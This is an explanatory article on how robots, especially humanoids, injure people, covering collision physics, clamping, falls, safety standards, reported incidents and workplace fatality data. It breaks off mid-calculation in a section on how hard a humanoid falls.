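# How a robot's body limits the harm it can do

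## How robots cause harm, and the argument from their bodily limits

Robots sense their surroundings and move in response, and like other machines they sometimes injure people. Whom they injure, and how badly, depends a good deal on the robot's body, including its mass, strength and balance, how far it can travel, and what its hands can do. Each of these properties limits some kinds of harm but not others. Factories have long managed the problem by keeping robots and people apart. That is harder with humanoids, which have a torso, two arms and usually two legs, and are built to work in places made for people. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025), a review of 121 studies, contrasts industrial cells, where barriers and strict procedures could keep people safe, with homes, hospitals and construction sites, where a robot has to keep adjusting to the people around it.

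A factory robot arm may weigh several hundred kilograms and could kill a person it struck at full speed. But it runs inside a work cell, an enclosed area that keeps people away from it. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, opening an interlocked gate must stop the machine. If someone could reach the moving parts before they stop, a lock must keep the gate shut until the danger is over. In normal operation the arm can hurt almost nobody, and the risk is mainly to technicians who enter the cell.

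A robot vacuum cleaner weighs a few kilograms and moves around the same floor as children, pets and elderly people. It can bump an ankle or trip someone. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of Roombas that have operated in private homes at more than 50 million.

The humanoid is far weaker than the arm, but often no barrier separates it from the public. The G1, a model from the Chinese company Unitree Robotics, weighs around 35 kg according to Asianet Newsable. In June 2026 a G1 in a clown wig kicked a boy in the stomach during a show in Xinjiang. He was not seriously hurt, according to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*. In November 2025 a staff member at a science museum in Xiangyang was steering a robot by remote control when it moved forward and kicked a five-year-old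 girl in the face. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches, according to City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her at Hubei*, and the museum blamed an operator who had misjudged the safe distance.

### Hazard, exposure, severity and risk

The arm is the strongest of these robots and the vacuum cleaner the weakest, but the order is roughly reversed when they are ranked by the number of people within reach. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), the international standard on risk assessment for machines, sets out most of the vocabulary used to distinguish these two rankings. Harm is physical injury or damage to health. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a moving arm or a hot pan, whether or not anybody is near it. A hazardous situation begins when a person is exposed to a hazard. Exposure depends on how many people are within a robot's reach, and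 for how long.

Severity is how bad the harm would be. The risk lexicon of OPSS, the British product-safety regulator, refers to European guidelines that sort injuries into four categories, largely by whether and how far a person can recover. The categories range from injuries that first aid can treat to lasting damage or death. ISO defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Exposure affects the probability, since a robot is more likely to hit someone if more people stand near it for longer.

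The standard leaves open how to combine the two quantities. Multiplying them is the simplest way, and it is enough to show how a strong robot can pose less risk than a weak one. The numbers here are invented. Let a kick that costs a child some teeth count as 10 units of harm and a death as 1,000. A technician enters the factory arm's cell 50 times a year, and once in 100,000 entries the interlock fails and the arm kills him:

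50 × 1/100,000 × 1,000 = 0.5 units a year.

The humanoid gives 200 shows a year with 20 children in reach at each, and every child has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a kick in the face:

200 × 20 × 1/10,000 × 10 = 4 units a year.

The humanoid poses eight times the risk of the arm in its cell, although its worst blow is a hundredth as severe. If the arm stood among the same children, with the same chance of a blow, its risk would rise from 0.5 to 400. Its low risk therefore comes from the fence and not from its body. The ranking also depends on how harms are weighted, and no standard can settle by definition how many teeth equal a life. If a death counts as 10,000 units, the arm in its cell is slightly riskier than the humanoid, at 5 against 4.

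### Routes to harm

A robot's body can hurt someone in several ways, and a property that closes one route may do nothing about another.

- In a blunt impact, a moving part of the robot strikes a person, as in the Xinjiang kick.
- In clamping, the robot traps a body part against something that does not give way, such as a wall or a table.
- In a fall, the robot topples onto someone, or goes down and strikes people with its limbs.
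- A held tool or payload does the damage when the robot cuts, burns or crushes a person with what it is carrying, or drops it on them.
- A task done wrongly causes harm through its result, as when a robot hands over the wrong medicine or leaves a stove on, and the robot need not touch the victim at all.

Blunt impact has the most developed measurements. Pagliarani and colleagues write the safety margin of a contact as 1 − F/F_max, where F is the force of the contact and F_max is the largest force acceptable for that person in that situation. A negative margin means the contact exceeds the limit. F depends on more than weight. A robot that looks soft can still deliver a harmful load if it moves fast, has a hard narrow edge, stores energy in a spring, or has a controller that pushes back too hard. F_max changes with the person, and a force that an adult tolerates easily may be far too much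 for an infant's head. The formula covers blunt impact and sustained pressure. Pagliarani and colleagues call for additional criteria for clamping, sharp tools, heat, electricity and chemicals, because passing a force test doesn't show that a robot is safe from those hazards.

According to NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference*, a humanoid at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026 lost its remote-control connection, fell onto its back and thrashed its arms and legs while engineers struggled to power it down. Under European law, no moving part of a machine, and no piece it is holding, may fall or fly off when the power or communication link fails. This is harder to guarantee for a walking robot, because it stays upright only by continual powered correction.

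A task done wrongly is the hardest of these harms to foresee. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that use learned models, gives the example of a robot told to find a cup, wash it and put it back. The gripper may close without securing the cup, or every motion may succeed and the cup may still be dirty, so the cup's cleanliness has to be checked separately. A dirty cup matters more in a hospital than in a kitchen.

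At least one reported case fits none of these routes and did not depend on the robot's mass or grip strength. In March 2026, a humanoid that a tutoring centre was using for promotion startled a woman in her seventies in Macau. Local police told the news agency Lusa that the robot never touched her, but she felt unwell and went to hospital (SOL, *Robô humanoide atinge menina no rosto na China*, 2026).

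### The argument from bodily limits

Many people find it natural to reason from the bodies of present robots to a reassuring view of today and a worried view of tomorrow. Set out in steps, the reasoning goes like this:

1. A robot can do only the harm its body can carry out.
2. Present robots are too small, too confined or too clumsy for most serious harm.
3. So the present risk is low.
4. Future humanoids will lose these limits.
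5. So the risk will rise.

The claim that a robot can do only what its body can carry out is close to a truism if it includes everything the body can set off. A finger strong enough to flip a light switch, for example, is strong enough to turn many gas taps. The claim supports the argument only if it means that the body's mass, strength and skill limit how severe the harm can be. This is plausible for a blow or a squeeze, since the energy comes from the robot's own weight and motors. But the heat in a pan of boiling oil comes from the stove, and when someone trips over a robot vacuum cleaner, the energy of the fall is their own. In those cases, the robot's body limits the severity of harm only if the robot also cannot release energy already present around it.

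The claim that robots are too small, too confined or too clumsy to do serious harm is true if, for every robot now in use and every route to serious harm, at least one of the three descriptions applies. The factory arm qualifies only because it is confined, and the vacuum cleaner qualifies because it is too small to do serious harm by hitting someone. *Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) divides humanoids into four classes of body: an upper body on a fixed base, an upper body on wheels, a legged robot without dexterous hands, and a full humanoid with legs and dexterous hands. The fixed robot cannot follow anyone into the next room, and the wheeled one cannot climb stairs. The legged robot without dexterous hands can go nearly anywhere a person can, but it is poorly equipped for any harm that takes dexterity, the ability to grasp, move and use varied objects with controlled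 force. The full humanoid is the only class for which the claim depends entirely on how well the robot performs in practice.

The same premise also requires distinguishing serious harm from slight harm before counting cases. Doctors told the family of the girl in Xiangyang that she may need laser treatment every six months for about three years, then surgery for the scar. A scale based on death would leave out her injury, but one based on recovery would rank it well above a bruise.

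Weak bodies mean low risk only if greater exposure does not offset the weakness, as it did in the invented example. The direct way to measure the risk is to divide injuries by the hours people spend within reach of robots. Press reports and incident databases record some of the injuries but none of the hours. SOL cites unnamed analysts who count about 15,000 humanoid installations worldwide in 2025, more than 85% of them in China. With so few robots in use, a short list of injuries is consistent with a low risk to the public at large and a rather high risk to a child in the front row. Anyone who calls the present risk low needs to specify which of these risks they mean.

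### Limits of physics, engineering and choice

Whether future humanoids will lose their limits depends on the kind of limit. Some limits follow from physics. A 4 kg vacuum cleaner moving at 0.3 metres a second has about 0.2 joules of kinetic energy (half the mass times the square of the speed). That is too little to break a bone, and new software won't change this while the body stays the same. Liu and colleagues treat a robot's structure, proportions and number of joints as fixed during operation, which is true of any one machine, but the manufacturer can make the next model heavier.

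Other limits come from current engineering. The robot's body would permit the action, but its sensors, motors or controllers are not yet good enough. A camera image gives evidence of an object's shape but can leave its mass and friction uncertain, as Gao and colleagues point out. A target that was right when the robot computed it can be out of date by the time the hand arrives. Research tends to overcome limits like these, though unevenly and not all at once.

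Other limits exist because someone chose them. ISO distinguishes three kinds of protective measure a designer can take. Inherently safe design removes a hazard or reduces its risk by changing how the machine is built or operates, for instance by lowering its top speed. Safeguarding, which ISO groups with complementary protective measures, adds guards or protective devices for the hazards that remain. Information for use consists of signs, signals and written instructions for the user. Operators add training and supervision. People can quickly undo many of these measures, or never take them at all.

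*5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人*, in the news magazine 中国新闻周刊 (China Newsweek, 2026), shows how weak such limits can be. Huang Nan, who runs operations at an amusement park with several small humanoids, said he requires trained operators, a safety attendant at every show and a cleared floor before any big move, and bans large, fast movements while the robots interact with children. He added that the trade has no common standard and that these precautions depend on self-discipline. The museum in Xiangyang had no hard barrier, no warning line and nobody assigned to keep watch. The company that ran the show there confirmed that the robot was a Unitree product, so a very similar machine might have performed under Huang's rules, with the same body but a much smaller chance of reaching a child's face. Cordons don't always prevent contact either. Asianet Newsable describes a robot, believed to be a G1,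 that was spinning and kicking inside a cordoned-off area when its arm swung into a child standing nearby.

The claim about future humanoids holds, then, only if the limits that matter most today come from engineering or choice, or if manufacturers build bigger bodies. There are signs of bigger bodies. Mint's *When humanoid robot fell during Kung Fu China demo* reports that in October 2026 Unitree released footage of a new humanoid, the H2-X, kicking in a car door and lifting the front end of a vehicle. The following day the robot stumbled in a side flip on stage and part of its leg came off. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, expects a breakthrough in physical AI within one to three years, though he has a commercial interest in that forecast. The claim also requires the limits to disappear in the same machine, because a humanoid that gains strength but stays behind a fence, or gains skilled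 hands but stays light, is still partly limited.

For risk to rise, it must also be true that nothing offsets the change. Better sensing might let a robot notice the child and stop its leg, and a hand that can use a kitchen knife can presumably also keep hold of a hot pan. But people's exposure to robots may grow very fast. China Newsweek cites market researchers who put China's robot rental business at about 1 billion yuan in 2025 and expect it to pass 10 billion in 2026. Revenue is only a rough guide to the number of performances, but if shows increased tenfold while the chance of a kick at each one halved, five times as many children would be kicked.

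## Mass, speed and trapping in collisions with people

How hard a robot hits depends on its speed and on its effective mass, the share of its mass that acts at the point of contact. Effective mass is usually much less than weight. When a robot arm swings at someone, its base stays where it is and the parts near the shoulder barely move, so they add little to the blow. For a body swinging about a pivot, Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, calculate the effective mass as

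m_eff = (J + m × l²) / d²

Here m is the mass of the swinging body, l the distance from the pivot to its centre of gravity, and d the distance from the pivot to the point of contact. J is the body's moment of inertia about its centre of gravity, which measures how widely its mass is spread. One test pendulum had a mass of 4.54 kg but behaved like a free mass of 2.58 kg at the point of contact. A uniform bar pivoted at one end has an effective mass of a third of its actual mass at the tip and four-thirds halfway along, where it moves at half the speed. A real arm has several joints, so its effective mass changes with its posture and direction of movement.

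A humanoid's effective mass therefore depends on how it hits someone. It may be only a few kilograms for a hand at the end of a swinging arm, but it is most of the robot's mass when the robot walks into someone chest-first.

### The German crash tests

Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2009), in *Requirements for Safe Robots*, describe what they believed were the first robot impacts measured at a standard car crash-test centre. Their group at the German Aerospace Center had developed a 14 kg arm with a reach of 1.1 m to work in direct contact with people. At the German automobile club ADAC, they drove it into a Hybrid III, the dummy that carmakers use in frontal crash tests. They chose a posture that combined high speed with a large effective mass, about 4 kg. They tested five speeds from 0.2 to 2 m/s, and the fastest was close to the arm's maximum. Instruments recorded the acceleration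 of the dummy's head, the forces on its neck and the compression of its chest.

Crash engineers convert such measurements into severity indices, which estimate how badly a living person would have been hurt. The best known is the Head Injury Criterion, or HIC:

HIC = (t₂ − t₁) × (average head acceleration between t₁ and t₂)^2.5

The acceleration is in multiples of gravity (g) and the time in seconds. The engineer picks the stretch of the impact that gives the highest score, up to 36 milliseconds long in the version used here. Because of the exponent, a steady 25 g for 10 milliseconds scores only about 31, while a steady 100 g for the same time scores 1,000. On the scale the German group used, a score of 650 means a 5% chance of serious injury and a score of 1,000 means a 20% chance.

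The arm scored about 29 at 2 m/s in the group's simulation. In the dummy tests, every index for the head, neck and chest fell in the lowest quarter of the green band, the mildest category in the European car-safety ratings. The group then let the arm, with its collision response switched off, hit a human volunteer at up to 2.7 m/s on the chest, abdomen and shoulder and up to 1.5 m/s on the head. They observed no injury.

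Because a light arm might be expected to do well, the group repeated the head impacts with three industrial robots weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kg, using a simplified copy of the dummy's head. These robots had effective masses of 12, 67 and 1,870 kg in the direction of the blow. The smallest scored even lower than the 14 kg arm because its tool was mounted on a safety flange that broke away on impact, so only 1.4 kg took part in the blow. The two largest scored almost the same, although one had 28 times the effective mass of the other. Up to 2 m/s, the chance of a serious head injury was at most about 0.15%. The group concluded that at such speeds even a very heavy robot is very unlikely to threaten the life of someone whose head is free to move. In an earlier paper, *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger admit that the low scores surprised the roboticists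 but not the staff of the crash-test centre.

The reason is that a free head moves away. If the contact behaves like a spring of stiffness k, the greatest force is

F = v × √(μk), where μ = (m_R × m_H) / (m_R + m_H)

m_R is the robot's effective mass, m_H that of the head, and μ is called the reduced mass. However heavy the robot becomes, μ can never exceed the mass of the head. An effective mass of 17 kg already produces 90% of the greatest possible force, which implies a head of about 4 kg, and by the same formula the light arm's 4 kg produces 71%. Haddadin and colleagues compare being hit by an enormously heavy robot to running into a wall at the same speed. At 2 m/s, a fast walk, this is painful but rarely dangerous.

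The effect of speed has no such ceiling. In a spring-like contact, acceleration rises in proportion to speed while the duration stays the same, so HIC should rise with speed to the power 2.5. The largest robot fits this rule well. Its HIC was 135 at 2.9 m/s and 246 at 3.7 m/s, where the rule predicts 248. Extrapolating to about 5.5 m/s gives an HIC of 650 for the same robot. This is why nobody should apply the reassuring finding to a humanoid performing roundhouse kicks, whose foot may move much faster than 2 m/s.

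Fast reactions by the robot did not help. The force of a hard blow to the head was over within 6 to 10 milliseconds, before the torque in the arm's joints had begun to rise. Even with an ideally fast sensor triggering the response, the motors could not remove the arm's energy in time. Soft padding reduced the impact. Protection from a quick, hard blow therefore has to come from the robot's speed, shape and covering before contact.

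### Injuries the indices miss

Car crash tests usually start at around 10 m/s. Engineers developed the Head Injury Criterion (HIC) mainly to separate life-threatening head injuries from lesser ones, and it measures how violently the whole head accelerates. Whether a cheekbone breaks depends on the force at one spot, and whether skin is cut depends on how much energy goes into a small area, so either injury can happen without the head accelerating much.

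The contact forces in the German tests reached thousands of newtons, enough to break some bones of the face. A heavy robot moving at only 0.5 to 1 m/s could fracture most of the facial and skull bones that the group simulated. The forehead is much tougher and generally withstood impacts up to about 2 m/s. These simulations assumed the stiffest contact in the medical literature, and the group estimates that they overstate the danger by up to a factor of two. Even so, a blow that scores as harmless in a car test can break someone's jaw. The kick in Xiangyang that caused a girl to lose four teeth might well have scored low too.

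The finding that heavy robots are safe at 2 m/s applies only to death and severe brain injury from a blunt blow to a head that is free to move. It doesn't rule out broken bones, lost teeth and cuts, which most people would still consider serious.

### Clamping

A head against a wall cannot move away, so Kirschner and colleagues treat its mass as practically infinite. The reduced mass μ then equals the robot's effective mass, and the force no longer has an upper limit as that mass increases. Raising the effective mass from 4 kg to 1,870 kg multiplies the force by about 22.

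The German group's simulations roughly agree with that simple formula. In them, each robot hits a trapped person at 2 m/s and then brakes as hard as it can. The chest results come from Haddadin and colleagues' earlier paper and include a grade on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 0 (no injury) to 6 (fatal).

| Robot's weight | Effective mass | Force on upper jaw | Force on forehead | Chest compression | Chest injury grade |
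|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 kg | about 4 kg | 1.2 kN | 3.5 kN | 14 mm | 0 |
| 54 kg | 12 kg | 2.2 kN | 6.9 kN | 31 mm | 0 |
| 235 kg | 67 kg | 5.1 kN | 16.3 kN | 66–67 mm | about 2 |
| 2,350 kg | 1,870 kg | 23.6 kN | 86.3 kN | 228–245 mm | 6 |

All four robots could break the upper jaw, and all but the lightest could break the forehead. The largest would compress the chest by roughly its whole depth, which no one would survive. The exact forces for the worst cases are unreliable, because the model stops being valid once a bone breaks and the robot meets less resistance. Extra mass soon stops mattering in free impacts, where the person can move away, but it can decide whether a trapped person lives. At 1 m/s the 14 kg arm put 0.6 kN on a trapped upper jaw, just below the 0.66 kN at which the group expected the bone to break.

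A light arm can also crush someone while hardly moving. This happens when it is nearly straight, and the mechanism is the one that lets a person hold a heavy door shut with a locked elbow. Take an arm with two links of equal length L, where each link makes an angle θ with the straight line from shoulder to hand. As θ shrinks, the elbow has to turn a long way to push the hand forward a little. The energy the motor puts in must equal the energy that comes out at the hand, so a small movement means a large force:

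F = τ / (L × sin θ)

where τ is the torque of the elbow motor. Suppose the links are 0.5 m long and the motor produces 100 newton-metres. With θ at 30 degrees, the hand pushes with 400 N. At 5 degrees it pushes with about 2,300 N, from the same motor. At zero the formula gives an infinite force, though in practice the joints flex or something gives way first.

Haddadin and colleagues calculated that a rigid version of the 14 kg arm with no collision detection could break a trapped upper jaw while the arm was still more than 27 cm short of full stretch. The bone is so stiff that it would break if the arm moved less than 7 mm further. The Head Injury Criterion (HIC) can't measure this risk because it is based on head acceleration, and the head barely accelerates here.

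But in this case the robot has time to react. If it stopped when the outside load on its joints reached 10% of their maximum torque, the dangerous zone shrank to about the last 2 cm. In a fuller simulation with a 2% threshold, the arm detected the contact and backed away before the jaw broke. Collision detection is therefore worth having against a slow squeeze, though it doesn't help against a hard, quick blow. But it has to work every time. A simpler precaution is to stop the arm from straightening fully near people. The group thought this would restrict the robot little in ordinary use. It may restrict a humanoid more, because reaching a high shelf takes a nearly straight arm.

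### The speed limit for contact

Designers who let a robot touch people usually rely on power and force limiting, which keeps its speed and force low enough that contact does not injure. In a crude version of this approach, the 2006 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, let a robot work alongside people if it moved no faster than 0.25 m/s, delivered at most 80 W, or pushed with at most 150 N. Haddadin and colleagues objected that these figures had no basis in injury research and restricted robots far more than blunt impacts required. They also noted that the standard did not consider particular tools, some of which might need even lower limits. According to *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hamad, Nertinger and colleagues, 2023), this kind of research on pain and injury influenced later standards, including ISO/TS 15066. That 2016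 technical specification sets separate limits for different parts of the body, and the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 incorporated its contact limits.

Its speed limit follows from conservation of energy. The specification treats the body part as a spring of stiffness k. At the moment of deepest compression, robot and body part are moving together, and the energy of their relative motion has gone into the spring. A spring pressed with force F holds an energy of F²/2k, and the relative motion began with ½μv², so

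F²/2k = ½μv²

Solving for speed gives v = F/√(μk), a rearrangement of the German group's force formula. Setting F to the largest force the specification permits gives the highest permitted speed.

For the chest, the usual constants are a force of 280 N for a brief contact, a stiffness of 25 N/mm (25,000 N/m) and a body mass of 40 kg. An arm with 4 kg of effective mass has a reduced mass of (4 × 40)/(4 + 40) = 3.64 kg, so

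v = 280 / √(3.64 × 25,000) ≈ 0.93 m/s.

With 40 kg of effective mass, the reduced mass is 20 kg and

v = 280 / √(20 × 25,000) ≈ 0.40 m/s.

In both cases the chest absorbs about 1.6 joules and compresses by about 11 mm. Increasing the effective mass tenfold cuts the permitted speed by a factor of only 2.3, partly because the chest can recoil. If the same chest were against a wall and the force limit stayed at 280 N, the permitted speed would be 0.89 m/s for the light arm, which is only slightly lower, and 0.28 m/s for the heavy one, which is nearly a third lower. A robot that keeps pushing needs an even stricter limit. The specification counts a contact as brief only if it lasts less than half a second.

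The limits are cautious for a healthy adult because, as Kirschner and colleagues point out, they are set at the onset of pain, not injury. The German volunteer took blows to the chest at nearly three times the 0.93 m/s that the formula allows for a similar arm. But the formula assumes blunt contact, and edged parts can cut skin at forces that would be harmless from a flat surface. Haddadin and colleagues also warn that the bone data they used, from tests on human cadavers, do not apply to children or elderly people, some of whom would live with home robots.

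Makers of humanoids may not be using the limits. David Brandt, chief technology officer of the robot-arm maker Universal Robots, writes in the company's *Beyond human imitation* that companies rarely apply these standards to humanoids, and that ISO 10218-1 leaves out risks that come from a robot moving around. His company sells a competing kind of machine, but anyone can check his second point against the published standard.

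### What has killed people

Most people killed by robots at work died in ways consistent with clamping. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the descriptions in a federal census of workplace deaths for terms such as "robot" and confirmed 41 cases. Fixed machines accounted for 34 of them. In 25 cases running machinery caught or compressed the worker, while the census classified only five deaths as blows from an object or equipment. Maintenance came up in 24 of the records, often because someone had gone in to clear a jam, clean a sensor or find a fault.

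The total is uncertain. Layne expects that his keywords missed some deaths, and EHS Today reports that the same federal institute had earlier counted at least 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015. The census categories are also broad, so "caught or compressed" may include workers whom a machine dragged in as well as those it pinned.

A robot needs little skill to kill a person by trapping them. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) describes a case from July 1984 in which a hydraulic robot at a die-casting plant fatally pinned a 34-year-old operator against a "safety pole" with its rear end rather than its gripper. He had 15 years' experience, and many considered him one of the most skilled people at the plant in working with its two robots.

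Layne does not record what each robot had at the end of its arm. The types he could report include robots serving die-casting and injection-moulding machines, welders, presses and automated forklifts, none of which needs anything like a human hand. Better hands may allow new kinds of harm, but a robot that is heavy or strong enough can kill without them by hitting or trapping someone.

Nonfatal injuries look similar. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) counts 77 robot accidents in US severe-injury reports from 2015 to 2022. Fixed robots caused 54 of them, mainly amputating fingers and breaking bones in the head and torso. Mobile robots mostly broke legs and feet.

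Nearly all this evidence comes from factories. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports that 355 of the 369 accidents that injured robot operators in Korea between 2009 and 2019 happened in manufacturing, which also uses most industrial robots. These records show how heavy machines injure workers who go near them, so they are poor evidence about a light humanoid in a kitchen. They are more relevant to trapping, because a kitchen also has walls, counters and doors that a robot could trap someone against.

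### Will humanoids stay light?

Some companies are trying to make home robots safe by making them light and soft. The company 1X advertises its home humanoid, NEO, at about 30 kg, while humanoids for factory work are often around twice as heavy. Pagliarani and colleagues favour light moving parts, smooth shapes and materials that yield and absorb energy, because these make an impact less severe even when collision avoidance has failed.

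The chest formula gives a rough estimate of how much a lower weight raises the permitted speed. If a light humanoid's arm has an effective mass of 2 kg and a heavy one's has 5 kg, the permitted speeds are about 1.3 and 0.8 m/s, a useful advantage for the light robot. The advantage is smaller when the whole robot walks into someone. If the body acts as one rigid mass, a 30 kg humanoid may touch a chest at 0.43 m/s and a 70 kg one at 0.35 m/s. Both speeds are well below an ordinary walking pace, so even the 30 kg robot would break the limit at that pace. A soft cover as springy as the chest would raise the permitted speed by about 40%. For the 30 kg robot, the new limit would be roughly 0.6 m/s, a larger gain than it would get from losing a few kilograms.

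Soft joints are less clearly a benefit. Haddadin and colleagues found that making their arm's joints springier would hardly reduce a hard blow to the head, because the motors were already decoupled from the impact. A spring can also store energy and release it during a swing, moving the arm faster than its motor could. They suggest that in the worst case a springy joint may be more dangerous than a stiff one, and that a robot with springy joints needs extra motion controls.

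Low mass also does little to limit how hard a robot can squeeze. A humanoid has to exert about 300 N to lift 30 kg, which is more force than the specification allows against a chest. It would need nearly 700 N to lift a 70 kg adult out of bed, more than the German group assumed would break an upper jaw. Buyers will presumably want robots that can lift laundry baskets, furniture and perhaps people. A manufacturer can cap the force in software and raise the cap for particular tasks, but then the protection depends on the software recognising which task the robot is doing and what is in the way.

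The strength of current humanoids is partly disputed. On 21 November 2025 Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the American humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California. He accuses it of dismissing several of his safety concerns because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). The suit alleges that impact tests on the company's F.02 robot produced more than twice the force needed to break an adult skull, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025). It also alleges that a malfunctioning robot narrowly missed an employee and gashed a steel refrigerator door. Robotics and Automation News gives the depth of the gash as three-quarters of an inch, while Futurism gives it as a quarter of an inch.

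Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired after warning Figure AI’s robot could 'fracture a human skull'*). The company also rejects his allegations and says it will contest them in court (Mike Kalil, *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*).

The claim about the skull is physically plausible, but its meaning depends on how the test was done. In the German simulations, the forehead breaks at roughly 4 kN, so twice that is about 8 kN. By their formula, an arm with 4 kg of effective mass would have to hit a free head at around 5 m/s to reach that force. Against a target that cannot move, 12 kg of effective mass produces most of it at 2 m/s. If Figure's engineers measured the force against a fixed plate, the result applies to someone whose head is against a wall. The same force measured on a free dummy head would mean that the robot can hit much harder.

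Low mass will limit harm only as long as manufacturers choose to build light robots, and Unitree's car-lifting H2-X suggests that some see a market for strength. Better motors could also weaken this limit without adding weight. A lighter motor with the same torque reduces an arm's effective mass, so the arm hits with less force at a given speed, but it can still squeeze just as hard and may be able to swing faster.

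## Balance and the danger of a falling humanoid

A table stands without effort because its weight rests inside the area between its legs. Most robots stay upright in much the same way. Bolts hold a factory arm to the floor, and a robot vacuum cleaner sits flat on its wheels. A walking humanoid stays upright by continually correcting its balance, which is called dynamic stability. Its sensors measure how far it is leaning, and its motors shift its weight or move a foot to keep it from falling.

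A standing humanoid can lean only slightly before it has to step or fall. If its centre of gravity is 90 cm above the floor and its toes reach 12 cm in front of the point directly below, a forward lean of about 8 degrees carries its weight past its toes. A robot that walks briskly goes past that point on purpose and catches itself with its next foot.

*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), the report of a study group at the engineering association IEEE, calls stability the most significant technical and safety obstacle to putting humanoids to work. A falling robot is a hazard, but poor balance is also a reason to keep humanoids behind barriers, which limits how many people they can hurt. If balance improves enough for the barriers to be removed, each robot may fall less often but with more people nearby.

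### The emergency-stop problem

Nearly every industrial machine has an emergency stop button. The simplest kind of stop, Category 0, cuts power to the motors immediately. A Category 1 stop keeps the motors powered until they have brought the machine to a halt, then cuts the power. Either is usually enough for a fixed arm, because its brakes lock the joints and hold the arm in place.

A Category 0 stop cuts power to a walking humanoid's motors, so the robot can no longer catch itself. In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans, chief technology officer of the safety company FORT Robotics, warns that the fall may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. For example, if a humanoid's arm is pressing a worker against a shelf, cutting the power might release the arm but bring the rest of the robot down on the worker. Michele Silva, who works for a safety engineering firm,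 described much the same danger to the Wall Street Journal in July 2026, according to Humanoid Guide's *Humanoid safety risks draw scrutiny as robots get heavier*.

Brakes don't reliably keep a humanoid from falling when its power is cut. If they lock every joint in mid-stride, while the robot's weight is ahead of its standing foot, it topples without bending. Without brakes, its knees fold and it slumps. Prather and Keller write that engineers must generally assume a locked pose is unstable, even though the conventional safe state for a fixed arm is locked joints with the power off.

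The American company Agility Robotics makes Digit, a humanoid that moves bins in warehouses. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, the third generation of Digit had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit could fall if it had trouble communicating with that controller. Agility next put a safety controller inside the robot, a dedicated industrial computer that can step in when the main software makes a mistake. It also gave Digit a Category 1 stop, so that the robot could halt under control before losing power. The company says even these changes could not guarantee the safety of people nearby, and it kept the robots at its customers' sites behind barriers.

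The functions of the onboard controller meet performance level d, the second strictest of five levels, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. That corresponds to one dangerous failure every one million to ten million hours. The rating covers only the controller, and a humanoid can slip on a wet floor while every component works perfectly. Prather and Keller therefore argue that failures per hour are a poor measure of balance, and that engineers should also measure how often a recovery succeeds under given conditions. They point to the safety analysis of self-driving cars, where the same problem arises because a car can misjudge a situation even when nothing in it has broken.

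### Brooks's three metres

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Rodney Brooks argues that walking humanoids are unsafe to stand beside and advises people to stay at least 3 metres away from full-size ones. Brooks began building humanoids at MIT in 1992 and later founded a company that sold thousands of robots to factories.

His argument starts from the difference between human and robot legs. People walk on springy legs whose tendons store energy in one step and return it in the next. Researchers have built mechanical walkers that can walk down a gentle slope without a motor. Today's humanoids are stiff, and they correct a loss of balance by using powerful electric motors to pump energy into the body. If the correction works, the legs shed the extra energy by pushing against the ground over the next few hundred milliseconds. But if it fails, the legs may have nothing to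 push against, and the energy stays in fast-moving metal limbs that hit anyone in the way.

A reader asked why the robot couldn't cut its motors when it sensed a fall. Brooks replied that the limbs are already moving by then, and switching off the motors does not remove the limbs' kinetic energy. He compared the result to a falling axe.

Brooks argues that the energy a humanoid needs grows much faster than its height, so people who have stood next to small ones, as he has, may underestimate the danger of larger ones. If every length in a robot grows by a factor s, its volume and therefore its mass grow by s³. From force = mass × acceleration, he concludes that a robot twice as tall needs 2³ = 8 times as much energy.

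But that equation gives the force, and energy is force times distance. The limbs of a robot twice as tall move twice as far, so at the same acceleration their energy is 8 × 2 = 16 times as great. Kinetic energy is ½mv², so Brooks's figure of 8 is right only if both robots' limbs move at the same speed.

A falling robot releases an energy of mgh, where m is its mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is how far its centre of gravity drops. Doubling the robot's height while keeping its proportions multiplies m by 8 and h by 2, so the energy grows 16 times. For a robot 50% taller, the energy grows about 5.1 times rather than the 3.4 times Brooks gives, which strengthens his warning.

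His example of doubling exaggerates the height gap between some of the robots now on show. Unitree's G1, the small humanoid in several of the incidents described earlier, is about 1.3 m tall. Agility's newest model, Digit 5, is 1.81 m tall and weighs 129 kg, according to techAU. Digit 5 is 1.39 times as tall as the G1, so by the fourth-power rule it would fall with 3.8 times the energy. The real ratio is about 5, because Digit 5 is heavier than a scaled-up G1 would be.

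Brooks has a commercial interest in the question, since his current company builds wheeled warehouse robots and has had to answer investors who expect humanoids to replace those robots. He also writes that he was far too close to an earlier model of Digit when it fell, and that he hasn't dared go near a walking one since.

### How hard a humanoid falls

A rough model gives an idea of the numbers. Treat the robot as a uniform rod of mass m and length L that tips over from upright while its foot stays in place. Its centre of gravity starts at half its height, so the fall releases

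E = mgL/2

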